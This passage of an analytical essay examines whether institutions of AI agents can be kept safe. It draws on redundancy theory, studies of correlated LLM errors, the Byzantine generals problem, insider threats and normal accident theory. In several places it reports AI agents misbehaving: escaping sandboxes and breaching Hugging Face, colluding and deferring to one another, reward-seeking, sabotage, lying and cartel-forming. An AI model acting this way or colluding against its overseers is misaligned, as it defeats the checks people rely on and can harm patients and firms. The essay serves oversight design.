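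It is debatable whether the July incident would count under California's definition. Nobody died or was injured. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking, though not an attack on a real company.

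The EU's AI Act has a different gap. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. According to TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, that duty begins when a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage. California defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, so an unreleased model can qualify.

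Faster reporting would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI went public the day after it linked its agents to the break-in, well within the reporting deadlines of 72 hours in New York and normally 15 days in California. The useful warnings came in May and June, when agents were leaving notes and reaching the internet but had not hurt anyone, and the two states' reporting laws barely cover events that small. Since then, attorneys general from fifteen states have told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's has issued a subpoena, but such inquiries also start after the harm.

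American pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses in confidence to a separate system that NASA has run since 1976, so the industry can learn about a hazard before it causes a crash. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is METR's list of cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. METR published it in May 2026 with 44 entries, the same month that OpenAI's agents began leaving each other notes.

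## Whether backups fail together

OpenAI's separate sandboxes all relied on one shared software service, so a weakness in that service could undo the separation for many agents at once. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when a single cause defeats several supposedly separate safeguards. How much an institution gains from redundancy, the tool optimists rely on most, depends largely on how often such failures happen.

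The mathematician John von Neumann set out the modern idea of redundancy in 1956, while working out how to build a dependable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Downer (2009) explains in *When Failure is an Option* that von Neumann's answer was to give the same data to several identical machines and accept the majority result. The whole could then be more reliable than any of its parts. Optimists hope for the same from institutions made of imperfect models.

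### What each extra check is worth

Suppose each check misses a fault with probability *p*, and the misses are independent. The chance that all *k* checks miss it is then *p*^*k*. Three checks that each miss 10% of faults would together miss only 0.1%.

Analysts who study nuclear accidents do not take independence for granted. Their simplest correction is the *beta-factor model*, in which a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that affects all the components. The chance that every check misses a fault becomes:

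β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)^*k*

If 30% of misses have a shared cause, three checks miss about 3% of faults, thirty times as many as before:

0.3 × 0.1 + (0.7 × 0.1)³ ≈ 0.030

Nearly all of this comes from the first term, which stays the same however many checks there are. The cost in false alarms, however, keeps rising. The last column of this table assumes that each check wrongly stops 2% of sound work, independently of the others, and that any one of them can stop it:

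| Number of checks | Faults missed, if misses are independent | Faults missed, if 30% of misses are shared | Sound work stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.03% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.00% | 7.8% |

The clinic-software firm ships 200 changes a day, and about two of them contain a dangerous defect. If its three checks failed independently, one such defect would reach the clinics every 500 days, but because the checks miss some of the same defects, one would get through every sixteen or seventeen days. A fourth check would lengthen that interval by about four hours and would stop nearly four more sound changes every day.

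The firm would do much better to change its existing checks. Halving the shared fraction to 15% would reduce missed faults to 1.6%, and halving each check's miss rate would reduce them to 1.5%. The firm could also stop work only when at least two of the three checks flag it. That would stop only about 0.1% of sound work, but it would miss 2.8% of faults even if the checks were fully independent.

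The firm could estimate its own shared fraction by planting defects and counting how many each reviewer misses and how many all of them miss. If three reviewers each miss 10% of the defects and all three miss the same 3%, the shared fraction is about 30%. The reviewers would have to work as they normally do during the test, because reviewers who defer to each other, or agents that join in each other's misconduct, are less independent than they seem when tested separately.

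### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. In *N-version programming*, several such versions run side by side and the majority answer is used. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (whose later work on systems safety is described above) suspected that people working separately would still make the same mistakes. They tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

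Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it. Each student wrote a program that used radar readings to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. They used a different set for each program, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

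Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this would have happened on about 127 tests if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together. In Knight and Leveson's first analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so one university's teaching does not explain the overlap.

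Some of the shared mistakes were ones many people would make. The program had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line, which happens when the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. One of the most experienced programmers also made several of the same mistakes as the others.

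Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a pioneer of the method, and several former students objected that the programming was casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics' own experiments had never tested for independence. The Los Angeles team had also given its programmers a 64-page specification that prescribed algorithms, which left them less room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs from four universities and also found that failures were not independent.

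Knight and Leveson have the better of this argument, but their reply also contains a good reason to use the method. A single program failed on about 700 tests in a million on average, and a vote among three failed on about 40. If three programs with that average failure rate had been independent, the vote would have failed on only one or two:

3 × 0.0007² ≈ 0.0000015

Voting was therefore far less reliable than the simple theory predicted, but still about 17 times better than using one program. Whether that is good enough depends on what the institution has promised. This would be a large improvement for the clinic-software firm, but a poor basis for telling a regulator that failure is practically impossible.

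The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most of the programs were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed, because an interceptor system has to produce a decision. Other systems can safely do nothing. Swedish railways, for example, ran two programs in a signalling system near Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the results differed. The firm can usually hold back a new release safely, so it can treat disagreement between reviewers as a reason to wait instead of counting votes.

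### The same experiment with AI programmers

Coding agents have made extra versions of a program easy to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. The agents wrote 69 programs, and the 48 that passed the first 200 tests went on to the million tests. At least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently.

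The programming language made little difference. Shape of Code counts 426 tests that at least two Pascal programs failed, and 424 each for Python and Rust. Since there were only 429 such tests altogether, at least 416 of them must have made two or more programs fail in every language. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. If they are right, clarifying the specification might help more than adding another programmer.

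Voting helped here too, though less than it had with the students. It cut the average number of failures about threefold, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. About 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. Some of those groups probably contained two faultless programs, which would outvote any third, so the 68% does not measure how often voting made up for a faulty program.

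### Do different language models share blind spots?

An institution that uses AI to check AI needs the checker to notice what the first model got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions on which two models were both wrong and counted how often they had picked the same wrong answer:

| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
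|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company had more errors in common. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors also affect grading, because a model judging another marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself. In these data, judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves.

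*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern using a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy. Nine models judged written answers without an answer key, and they gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, and fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 when the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers correct more often than those of a larger Llama model, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

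Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. A firm that upgrades all its reviewers at once should see fewer misses, but a larger share of those that remain may be common to every reviewer. The trend is a correlation across models from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers did not establish its cause.

Work from 2026 puts a figure on what a panel of models is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, the effective number of independent votes among *k* judges is:

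*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth little more than two:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. The panel also did no better than its best member. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and some of the questions were debatable, but the result was similar on a different task with fixed answers. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth four to six independent votes, so human panels also share errors, but to a lesser extent.

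Correlations between pairs of models may understate how often all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, whereas the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. A method that chooses among the models' answers can't be right when all of them are wrong, so its error rate on the full set would be at least 5.2%. However, this estimate rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would make every model look wrong.

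### Is it enough to buy a second brand?

The obvious remedy is to use a reviewer from another developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps with 15 open-weight models that judged whether statements were true. If two models wrongly accept a false statement with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept it with probability:

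*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the same activity, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, mainly because some models were much more accurate than others. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that when a firm chooses a reviewer, the model's family matters less than its accuracy.

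That conclusion depends on the models making many mistakes. If each reviewer accepts 1% of false statements and the correlation is 0.3, both accept about 0.3%, and independence accounts for almost none of it:

0.01² + 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0031

So a firm should get good reviewers first. Once it has them, it has more to gain from making them different from one another than from improving them further.

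These studies also suggest that the 30% in the earlier example is realistic. If two checks each miss 10% of faults, a shared fraction of 30% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. Gorbett and colleagues measured 0.25 for the models' text answers, and Kohli measured 0.39. Neither study involved code review, and reviewers that run on the same model, like those at the clinic-software firm, may well have a larger shared fraction.

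The models in these studies mostly saw the same material and answered the same question. An institution can also vary what each reviewer sees, which made a difference even between copies of Mythos 5. This may matter more than using models from different companies, because another company's model could easily approve the same doubled dose if it reads the same misleading ticket.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model about a statement and its opposite, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and, separately, whether it is greater. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models do so, they share an error. For the models' text answers, this method found between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the data. It missed the rest because both models consistently accepted the false statement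 and rejected the true one. The firm could apply this method by asking its reviewers, in separate sessions, whether a change alters any dose and whether it leaves every dose unchanged.

### When the safeguard causes the accident

A useless backup wastes time and money. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan argued that backups can also make a system more dangerous. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites, but Sagan thought that more guards might make the sites less secure.

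One way a safeguard can fail is by causing the accident it was meant to contain. In 1966, zirconium blocked the coolant in the Fermi reactor and caused a meltdown. The zirconium was part of a device for spreading out molten fuel if the core melted.

In 1968 the United States had a radar at Thule in Greenland to warn of a Soviet missile attack. If the base went silent, commanders would need to know whether it had been destroyed or had only lost its communications, so the Air Force kept a bomber circling nearby to look. On 21 January a fire broke out on the bomber while it was carrying four hydrogen bombs, and it crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base, killing one of its crew of seven. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion might have destroyed the radar, the communications and the bomber together.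 Commanders would have expected to see the same thing in a Soviet attack, so the bomber that was meant to prevent a false alarm could have caused a very convincing one.

Sagan's other two mechanisms involve human behaviour. Guards who know others are watching may watch less carefully. Shen and colleagues suspect the same diffusion of responsibility among AI reviewers. An organisation that feels safer may also take more risks. Downer suggests this contributed to the *Challenger* launch, because NASA was reassured by the second O-ring behind the first.

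The cases show that safeguards can backfire, but not how often they do. When a backup prevents an accident, there is no disaster to study, so a collection of disasters will make backups look worse than they are. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-cause errors. A simulation can show that Sagan's argument is consistent, but real guards might behave differently.

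An example from Downer makes it easier to say when an extra part does harm. Imagine an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. If engines fail independently, the chance of losing an aircraft with two engines is 2.8%:

1 − 0.99² + 0.09² ≈ 0.028

With four engines it is 3.9%:

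1 − 0.99⁴ + 0.09⁴ ≈ 0.039

The extra engines almost eliminate the risk of losing all power, but they increase the chance of an explosion. Boeing has made the same argument for giving its 777 two engines, using far smaller probabilities. At the clinic-software firm, the risk added by a reviewing agent depends on what the agent can do. A reviewer that can only read a change and reject it might delay an urgent repair, but one that can also edit the code or open patient records could cause serious harm itself, as an extra engine could by exploding.

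### Why redundancy works in aviation

Commercial aircraft are the best evidence against Sagan's argument. They depend on backups for nearly everything, from engines and hydraulics to pilots, and they are extremely safe. Downer, who criticizes the calculations behind this record, still calls redundancy the most important tool for building very reliable machines.

Aircraft and rockets have also had common-cause failures. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. The industry had considered this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted once the aircraft had descended out of the ash. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems. In 1996 the Ariane 5 rocket's main and backup computers, which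 were identical, shut down within milliseconds of each other after both received a number too large for their software.

Designers try to make such failures rarer by separating the backups. They put engines in casings that can contain a broken blade, and they may measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, which are unlikely to go wrong for the same reason. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must now also have different people do the same job on each engine. On one Lockheed L-1011, the same staff had serviced all three engines and left the same seals out of each, so all three leaked oil. The firm runs the same risk if one manager agent writes the instructions for every reviewer.

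Someone or something also has to decide which of two disagreeing systems to believe. Engineers cannot just duplicate the part that decides, because they would then need another part to choose between the duplicates, so they try to keep it simple. At the clinic-software firm, a short program that counts approvals would do this job better than another agent.

Downer mainly argues that nobody can prove in advance how reliable all this makes an aircraft. American regulators require critical systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours. To be 95% sure of that from testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand copies running day and night roughly 340 years.

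If a system and its backup each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, and their failures are independent, engineers can multiply the two to get a one in 100 million chance that both fail, without testing for anything so rare. But the direct way to establish independence is to run both systems together and see how often they fail at the same time, which would take as long as testing for the one in 100 million rate itself. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, likewise concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at such low failure rates. Design diversity does not remove the difficulty, because no one can measure precisely how much more independent it makes the systems.

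According to Downer, new aircraft usually turn out to be about as safe as regulators predict, but mainly because of experience with earlier aircraft rather than the calculations. Regulators know how those aircraft performed over decades of service, and they insist that new designs closely resemble them. Few other technologies have such a long record of use and accidents to learn from.

A developer may replace an AI model within months, and the new one may have blind spots that the old one lacked. A firm can copy the aviation approach on a small scale by replacing one AI reviewer at a time and keeping an older model, whose mistakes it has already catalogued, alongside the new one. The older reviewer will probably miss more defects, but it is still worth keeping if it catches planted defects that the new reviewers all miss.

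## Whether an institution can withstand members who work against it

Backups can fail together even when every reviewer wants to catch the fault. Both accident theories mostly study people who want to prevent accidents, such as the carrier crews and the operators at Three Mile Island. An institution has a harder problem if some of its members want an outcome it exists to prevent, because those members can choose when and where to fail.

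### Loyal and disloyal generals

The best-known theoretical result on this problem is fairly encouraging. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), asked how a computer could keep working when a broken component sends conflicting information to the others. They told the problem as a story. Several generals of the Byzantine army surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. Some are traitors, who may tell anyone anything. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, the lieutenants, who need a procedure that guarantees two things:

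- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order the commander sent.

Such a procedure exists only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. To tolerate *m* traitors, the army needs *n* generals, where

*n* ≥ 3*m* + 1

Ten generals can therefore tolerate three traitors, but nine can tolerate only two. The result assumes that loyal generals follow the procedure exactly, that every message arrives unaltered, that the recipient knows who sent it, and that everyone notices when an expected message doesn't arrive. The basic version also assumes that every general can contact every other directly.

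The case of a commander with two lieutenants, Anna and Boris, shows why three generals cannot coordinate reliably if one is a traitor. The commander tells Anna to attack, but Boris tells her that the commander told him to retreat. Anna cannot tell whether Boris is lying or the commander gave them different orders, because she receives the same messages in both cases. Since the commander might be loyal, she has to attack. By the same reasoning, Boris has to retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A disloyal commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

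Adding a fourth general solves this. Each of the three lieutenants tells the others what the commander said, then follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and compare the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. The limit for larger armies follows from the fact that three generals can't tolerate one traitor. If nine generals could tolerate three traitors, then three generals could tolerate one, by each playing the parts of three.

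Tolerating more traitors takes more rounds of relaying what others reported, and ten generals guarding against three traitors need over 3,000 messages to agree on a single order. But if the generals can sign messages with signatures that nobody can forge, they can tolerate any number of traitors. If the commander sent Anna and Boris different orders, they would show each other the signed orders and know that the commander was lying. Software can sign messages with little computation, so an institution of AI agents can use this method more easily than an army with messengers.

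### Agreement without good judgement

The theorem guarantees that loyal members act together, but what they agree to do may still be unwise. Ten loyal generals could agree to attack a city they have no hope of taking. Lamport and colleagues point out that if a faulty device supplies meaningless data, their method only ensures that every processor uses the same meaningless data. If the generals vote on their own opinions, a few traitors can change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and they thought that neither choice could then be called bad. This is less reassuring for the clinic-software firm, because its loyal reviewers might be evenly split over a dose that any pharmacist would reject.

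Language models may also fail to follow the procedure. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents could settle on a number between 0 and 50. No agent had a reason to prefer any number, and there were no traitors, yet only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Larger groups did worse. Mentioning that traitors might be present, when none were, cut the better model's success from 75.4% to 59.1%. When there were real traitors, the groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a wrong answer. These traitors had to send everyone the same message, which made the task easier than the generals' problem.

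A fixed rule outside the agents can help a lot. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, gave a similar task to 15 honest agents and a few traitors, well within the theorem's limit. In one test, a program removed the six highest and six lowest proposals before each agent saw the rest:

| Traitors | Runs ending in agreement, without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
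| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, and the traitors pushed towards extreme numbers, which the rule removes. Both studies also used small models, and today's best models would probably agree more often without help. Still, the rule worked without anyone identifying the traitors, and the optimists hope institutions can do the same.

### One trigger, many traitors

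The more serious difficulty is that somebody has to set a limit on the number of traitors in advance. If each of ten agents independently has a 5% chance of turning disloyal, the chance that four or more turn, which is too many for the theorem, is about one in 1,000. But if all ten run on the same model and a single trigger turns every copy, the chance is 5%, about fifty times higher, and adding more copies would not reduce it.

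Anderson describes two ways that copies of a model could turn against an institution together. An idea could spread from agent to agent, or many agents could meet the same feature of a shared workplace, such as a company's code, and all react badly to it. Neither requires a hidden plan or a goal that the model holds all the time, so evidence that a model has no lasting hostile goal is not enough to show that its copies won't act together against the institution. Anderson recommends monitors that run on a different model, preferably from a different family. Anderson cites a 2026 study that found the spread of bad ideas between agents easy to limit at present, but suspects that this spread is hard to simulate realistically.

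A single cause can also turn several people against an institution at once. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. The thieves held both managers' families hostage, according to *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014). The two-person rule relied on two senior managers being unlikely to become dishonest at the same time, but coercion could defeat it even if both were honest.

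### What organisations miss about their own people

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan collected such cases to help nuclear sites learn from other industries. Insiders committed or helped with every nuclear material theft whose circumstances are known. In one database of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites, guards were responsible for 41%.

One of Bunn and Sagan's cases is the murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in October 1984. After she ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, she received death threats, and her security staff prepared for an attack from outside. Officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. She refused, because she could not claim to be secular while removing one community from her own house. Two of those guards, one of them a long-serving favourite, shot her. Bunn and Sagan criticise leaders who overrule security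 staff for political reasons, but judging guards by their religion would have been unfair to nearly all of them and a poor way to identify the dangerous ones. A precaution that applied to every guard would have been better.

The shooting at Fort Hood in Texas is a clearer failure to act on warnings. In November 2009 Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people and wounded 29. He had defended suicide bombing to colleagues for years, and investigators had intercepted his emails to a suspected terrorist. Bunn and Sagan give several reasons why nobody stopped him:

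- Removing an officer was slow and difficult, and the army was short of psychiatrists.
- Detailed records stayed at each base, and the army destroyed them when an officer moved. The reports that followed Hasan were all positive.
- His superiors knew he would soon be another base's problem.
- Some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look discriminatory.
- Two offices of an FBI-led task force each believed that the other was watching his emails.

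Organisations that see their staff as a carefully chosen elite have a further reason to discount warnings. They encourage loyalty because it helps people work together, and managers then come to overestimate it. Casinos and diamond mines, by contrast, assume that some employees will steal. In a survey of nuclear security experts, most considered a lone insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders working together. Yet conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database.

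A study of computer sabotage by insiders found that 97% had worried a colleague or supervisor beforehand. This sounds as if the warnings were easy to read, but the figure leaves out everyone who caused concern and did nothing wrong. Suppose that a company of 10,000 has five saboteurs and that 5% of the other employees also worry somebody. About 505 people then attract concern, and fewer than one in a hundred of them is a saboteur:

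(0.97 × 5) ÷ (0.97 × 5 + 0.05 × 9,995) ≈ 0.0096

Managers who ignore most such concerns are therefore usually right. Perrow's point about hindsight applies here too, although managers had less excuse in Hasan's case, where the signs were much stronger than ordinary odd behaviour. Bunn and Sagan also chose their cases because something had gone badly wrong, so their guide gives little idea of how often ordinary precautions work.

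Some of these obstacles disappear with AI agents. A firm can replace an agent without an awkward meeting, and can keep the agent's records when it changes jobs. But a firm may be reluctant to lose a model, much as the army was reluctant to lose a psychiatrist. If every agent at the clinic-software firm runs on one model, withdrawing that model stops nearly all the work, so the firm has a strong reason to explain away a warning about it. Having a second model that can take over would make it easier for the firm to take warnings seriously.

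Insiders also don't have to be malicious to do harm. The best evidence suggests that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist, posted the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, mainly to revive interest in anthrax research. Bunn and Sagan think he probably did not intend to kill anyone. At Y-12, an American nuclear weapons site, managers of the guard force gave guards up to three weeks' notice of which buildings a mock attack would target. The guards scored "outstanding", and their employer collected $2.2 million in bonuses. The guards need not have wanted a real theft to succeed, but the guard force pursued a high score, as the reward-seeking versions of o3 did, and the site lost its best measure of whether its defences worked.

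### Would AI systems collude against their overseers?

An institution could use some AI systems to expose others, as Drexler's open agency does. But, as Drexler describes the opposing view, many researchers assume that several very capable systems would inevitably collude and act as one. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which adapts an earlier report of Drexler's, argues that collusion depends on circumstances people can choose. The table sets some of these circumstances against the clinic-software firm:

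| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | At the firm |
|---|---|---|
| It needs few members | It needs many members | One coder and a few reviewers |
| Some members can manage without the rest | One defector can ruin it | Depends on whether one rejection blocks a release |
| Members have similar histories and aims | Members have different histories and opposed aims | All run on the same model |
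| Anyone can talk to anyone | Information passes through a few narrow channels | Agents share tickets and comments |
| Members deal with each other repeatedly and see what the others do | Each decision stands alone | 200 changes a day |

Drexler adds that most of the right-hand conditions are useful anyway. A firm that wants good answers will ask several different systems and have others criticise the results.

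Critics reply that it is arrogant to expect to stop twenty systems much cleverer than people from cooperating when they would all benefit from it. The systems might work out what the others would do without communicating. Only systems with exactly opposite goals would have no reason to cooperate, and developers don't know how to give models goals that precise. Drexler answers that one working arrangement is enough to show that collusion is avoidable, while the claim that it is inevitable needs something close to a proof. This is logically sound, but it does not help someone who has to choose an arrangement and cannot tell whether it will work.

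Similar training makes the problem worse. Different models learn from much of the same text, and copies of one model have exactly the same training. Drexler accepts that copies may support one another's deceptions, and that for some purposes an institution must treat them as a single source of information. Developers also train agents to assist other agents. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes this training played an important part in making its agents defer to one another in July 2026. Hundreds of agents took part in that incident, which fits Drexler's conditions for easy collusion fairly well. Most of the agents were copies, they could communicate freely on a message board, and those that refused to take part could not stop the rest. The incident is stronger evidence against the way OpenAI arranged its agents than against Drexler's theory, but it also shows that an institution may wrongly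 believe it has separated its agents.

Market experiments test whether different brands are enough. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had four AI sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. The sellers ran on small models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and the markets contained one, two or all four of these models. Collusion is scored here as the share of the extra profit, above ordinary competition, that a monopoly could have made:

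collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Markets with only Claude sellers scored 79%, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. The GPT sellers scored nothing, but only because they set prices so high that they drove customers away. Overall, mixed markets did not score significantly lower than single-model ones. Only the market with one seller of each kind scored significantly below the single-model average. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had likewise found little difference between mixed and matched pairs. Sellers in Lee's market had an incentive to defect, since a seller could raise its profit that round from 0.20 to 0.34 by undercutting three others charging the monopoly price.

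These results suggest that buying from several developers is not enough to prevent collusion. They are weaker evidence against Drexler's full proposal, because the sellers all had the same goal, saw one another's prices and met again every round, and none of them had the job of exposing the others.

Giving agents opposed goals has its own dangers. According to Anderson, when Anthropic gave Claude agents conflicting instructions for the same codebase, they often sabotaged one another. After training meant to help it resist hostile agents, Claude also lied and formed illegal cartels in a simulated business. An institution would do better to give a reviewer the narrow task of finding faults than a general goal of defeating its colleagues.

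Drexler argues more convincingly than his critics that collusion between AI models is avoidable, at least for models of roughly today's ability. But the critics are right that collusion is easy under the arrangements companies find convenient. Neither side has enough evidence to be confident about systems much smarter than their overseers.

### Three answers for the clinic-software firm

If the firm's agents make only scattered errors, it has no traitors to guard against. The Byzantine procedure would handle these errors, because it tolerates any kind of fault, but ordinary independent reviews are simpler and need fewer resources.

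The theorem does not protect against a shared bias. Agents that all consider the wrong rounding harmless are like loyal generals who agree on a bad plan. In that case, the firm needs a pharmacist or an independent source of information more than a better voting procedure.

If some agents pursue another goal, the answer depends on how many can turn at once. Suppose that every reviewer sends its vote to a simple counting program that no agent can alter. No reviewer can then tell different colleagues different things, so the firm needs fewer members than the generals do. With *m* disloyal reviewers, it can require *m* + 1 approvals. The disloyal ones cannot approve a bad change by themselves, and the loyal ones can approve a good change without them if

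*n* ≥ 2*m* + 1

Three reviewers could therefore tolerate one traitor, provided that the two loyal ones judge correctly. But the firm has to count models instead of agents. If all three reviewers run on the coder's model, one trigger could make traitors of the coder and every reviewer, and the firm could tolerate no traitors. It would need three models that are unlikely to become traitors for the same reason, and Lee's results suggest that using three different brands does not guarantee this.

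For changes that affect prescriptions, the firm should go further and let any reviewer block a release until a person has examined the objection. One loyal reviewer could then stop a bad change even if all the others were disloyal, as long as the person judged the objection correctly. A disloyal reviewer could delay good changes, but a delay is usually safe, and if a reviewer kept blocking sound work, the firm would have a reason to investigate it.

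## Whether AI institutions can be kept simple and slow enough to correct

Letting any reviewer hold a release until a person has examined it works only if the release can wait and the person can understand the problem. Tight coupling leaves too little time for the examination, and interactive complexity makes the problem too hard to understand. If Perrow is right, an institution's safety depends heavily on how tightly coupled and interactively complex it is, and on whether anyone can change that.

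### Do complex, tightly coupled plants have more accidents?

Hopkins complained that nobody had a way to measure complexity or coupling. Frederick Wolf tried to measure both in American oil refineries, first in a doctoral dissertation and then in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). Such tests are rare. Sammarco, in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, knew of only one earlier attempt to quantify the theory, Wolf's.

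Wolf studied 36 refineries over the years 1992 to 1997. He treated each one as a set of processing units joined by pipes, with points where operators monitor or control parameters such as flow, pressure and temperature. As Sammarco explains, Wolf's index of complexity is the number of different states the whole refinery could be in. He calculated it by multiplying together the number of possible states, *Q*, of each of the *N* parameters:

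*C* = *Q*₁ × *Q*₂ × … × *Q*ₙ

Wolf judged how tightly coupled a refinery was by its type of process. He classed continuous processes as tightly coupled because they have to run in a fixed order with little slack, and batch and semi-continuous processes as looser because their timing is more flexible. Refineries that were both complex and tightly coupled had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions. Perrow praised an earlier version of this work in *Accidents, Normal*.

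The result is what Perrow's theory predicts, but the size of the refineries could explain much of it. If every parameter has three possible states, the index is 3 to the power of the number of parameters, so a refinery with more parameters always scores higher, however they are connected. A bigger refinery also has more pipes that can leak, so it would have more accidents even if no failure interacted with another. Sammarco describes the method in detail and mentions no adjustment for size. Continuous plants may also run for more hours a year.

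A stronger test would measure whether accidents rise faster than plant size. A plant that grows from 1,000 parts to 2,000 has twice as many parts that can fail, but about four times as many pairs of parts (1,999,000 instead of 499,500). If unexpected combinations cause many of the accidents, the larger plant should have more than twice as many accidents. The test would also have to separate these accidents from ordinary ones, such as a release caused by a single corroded pipe.

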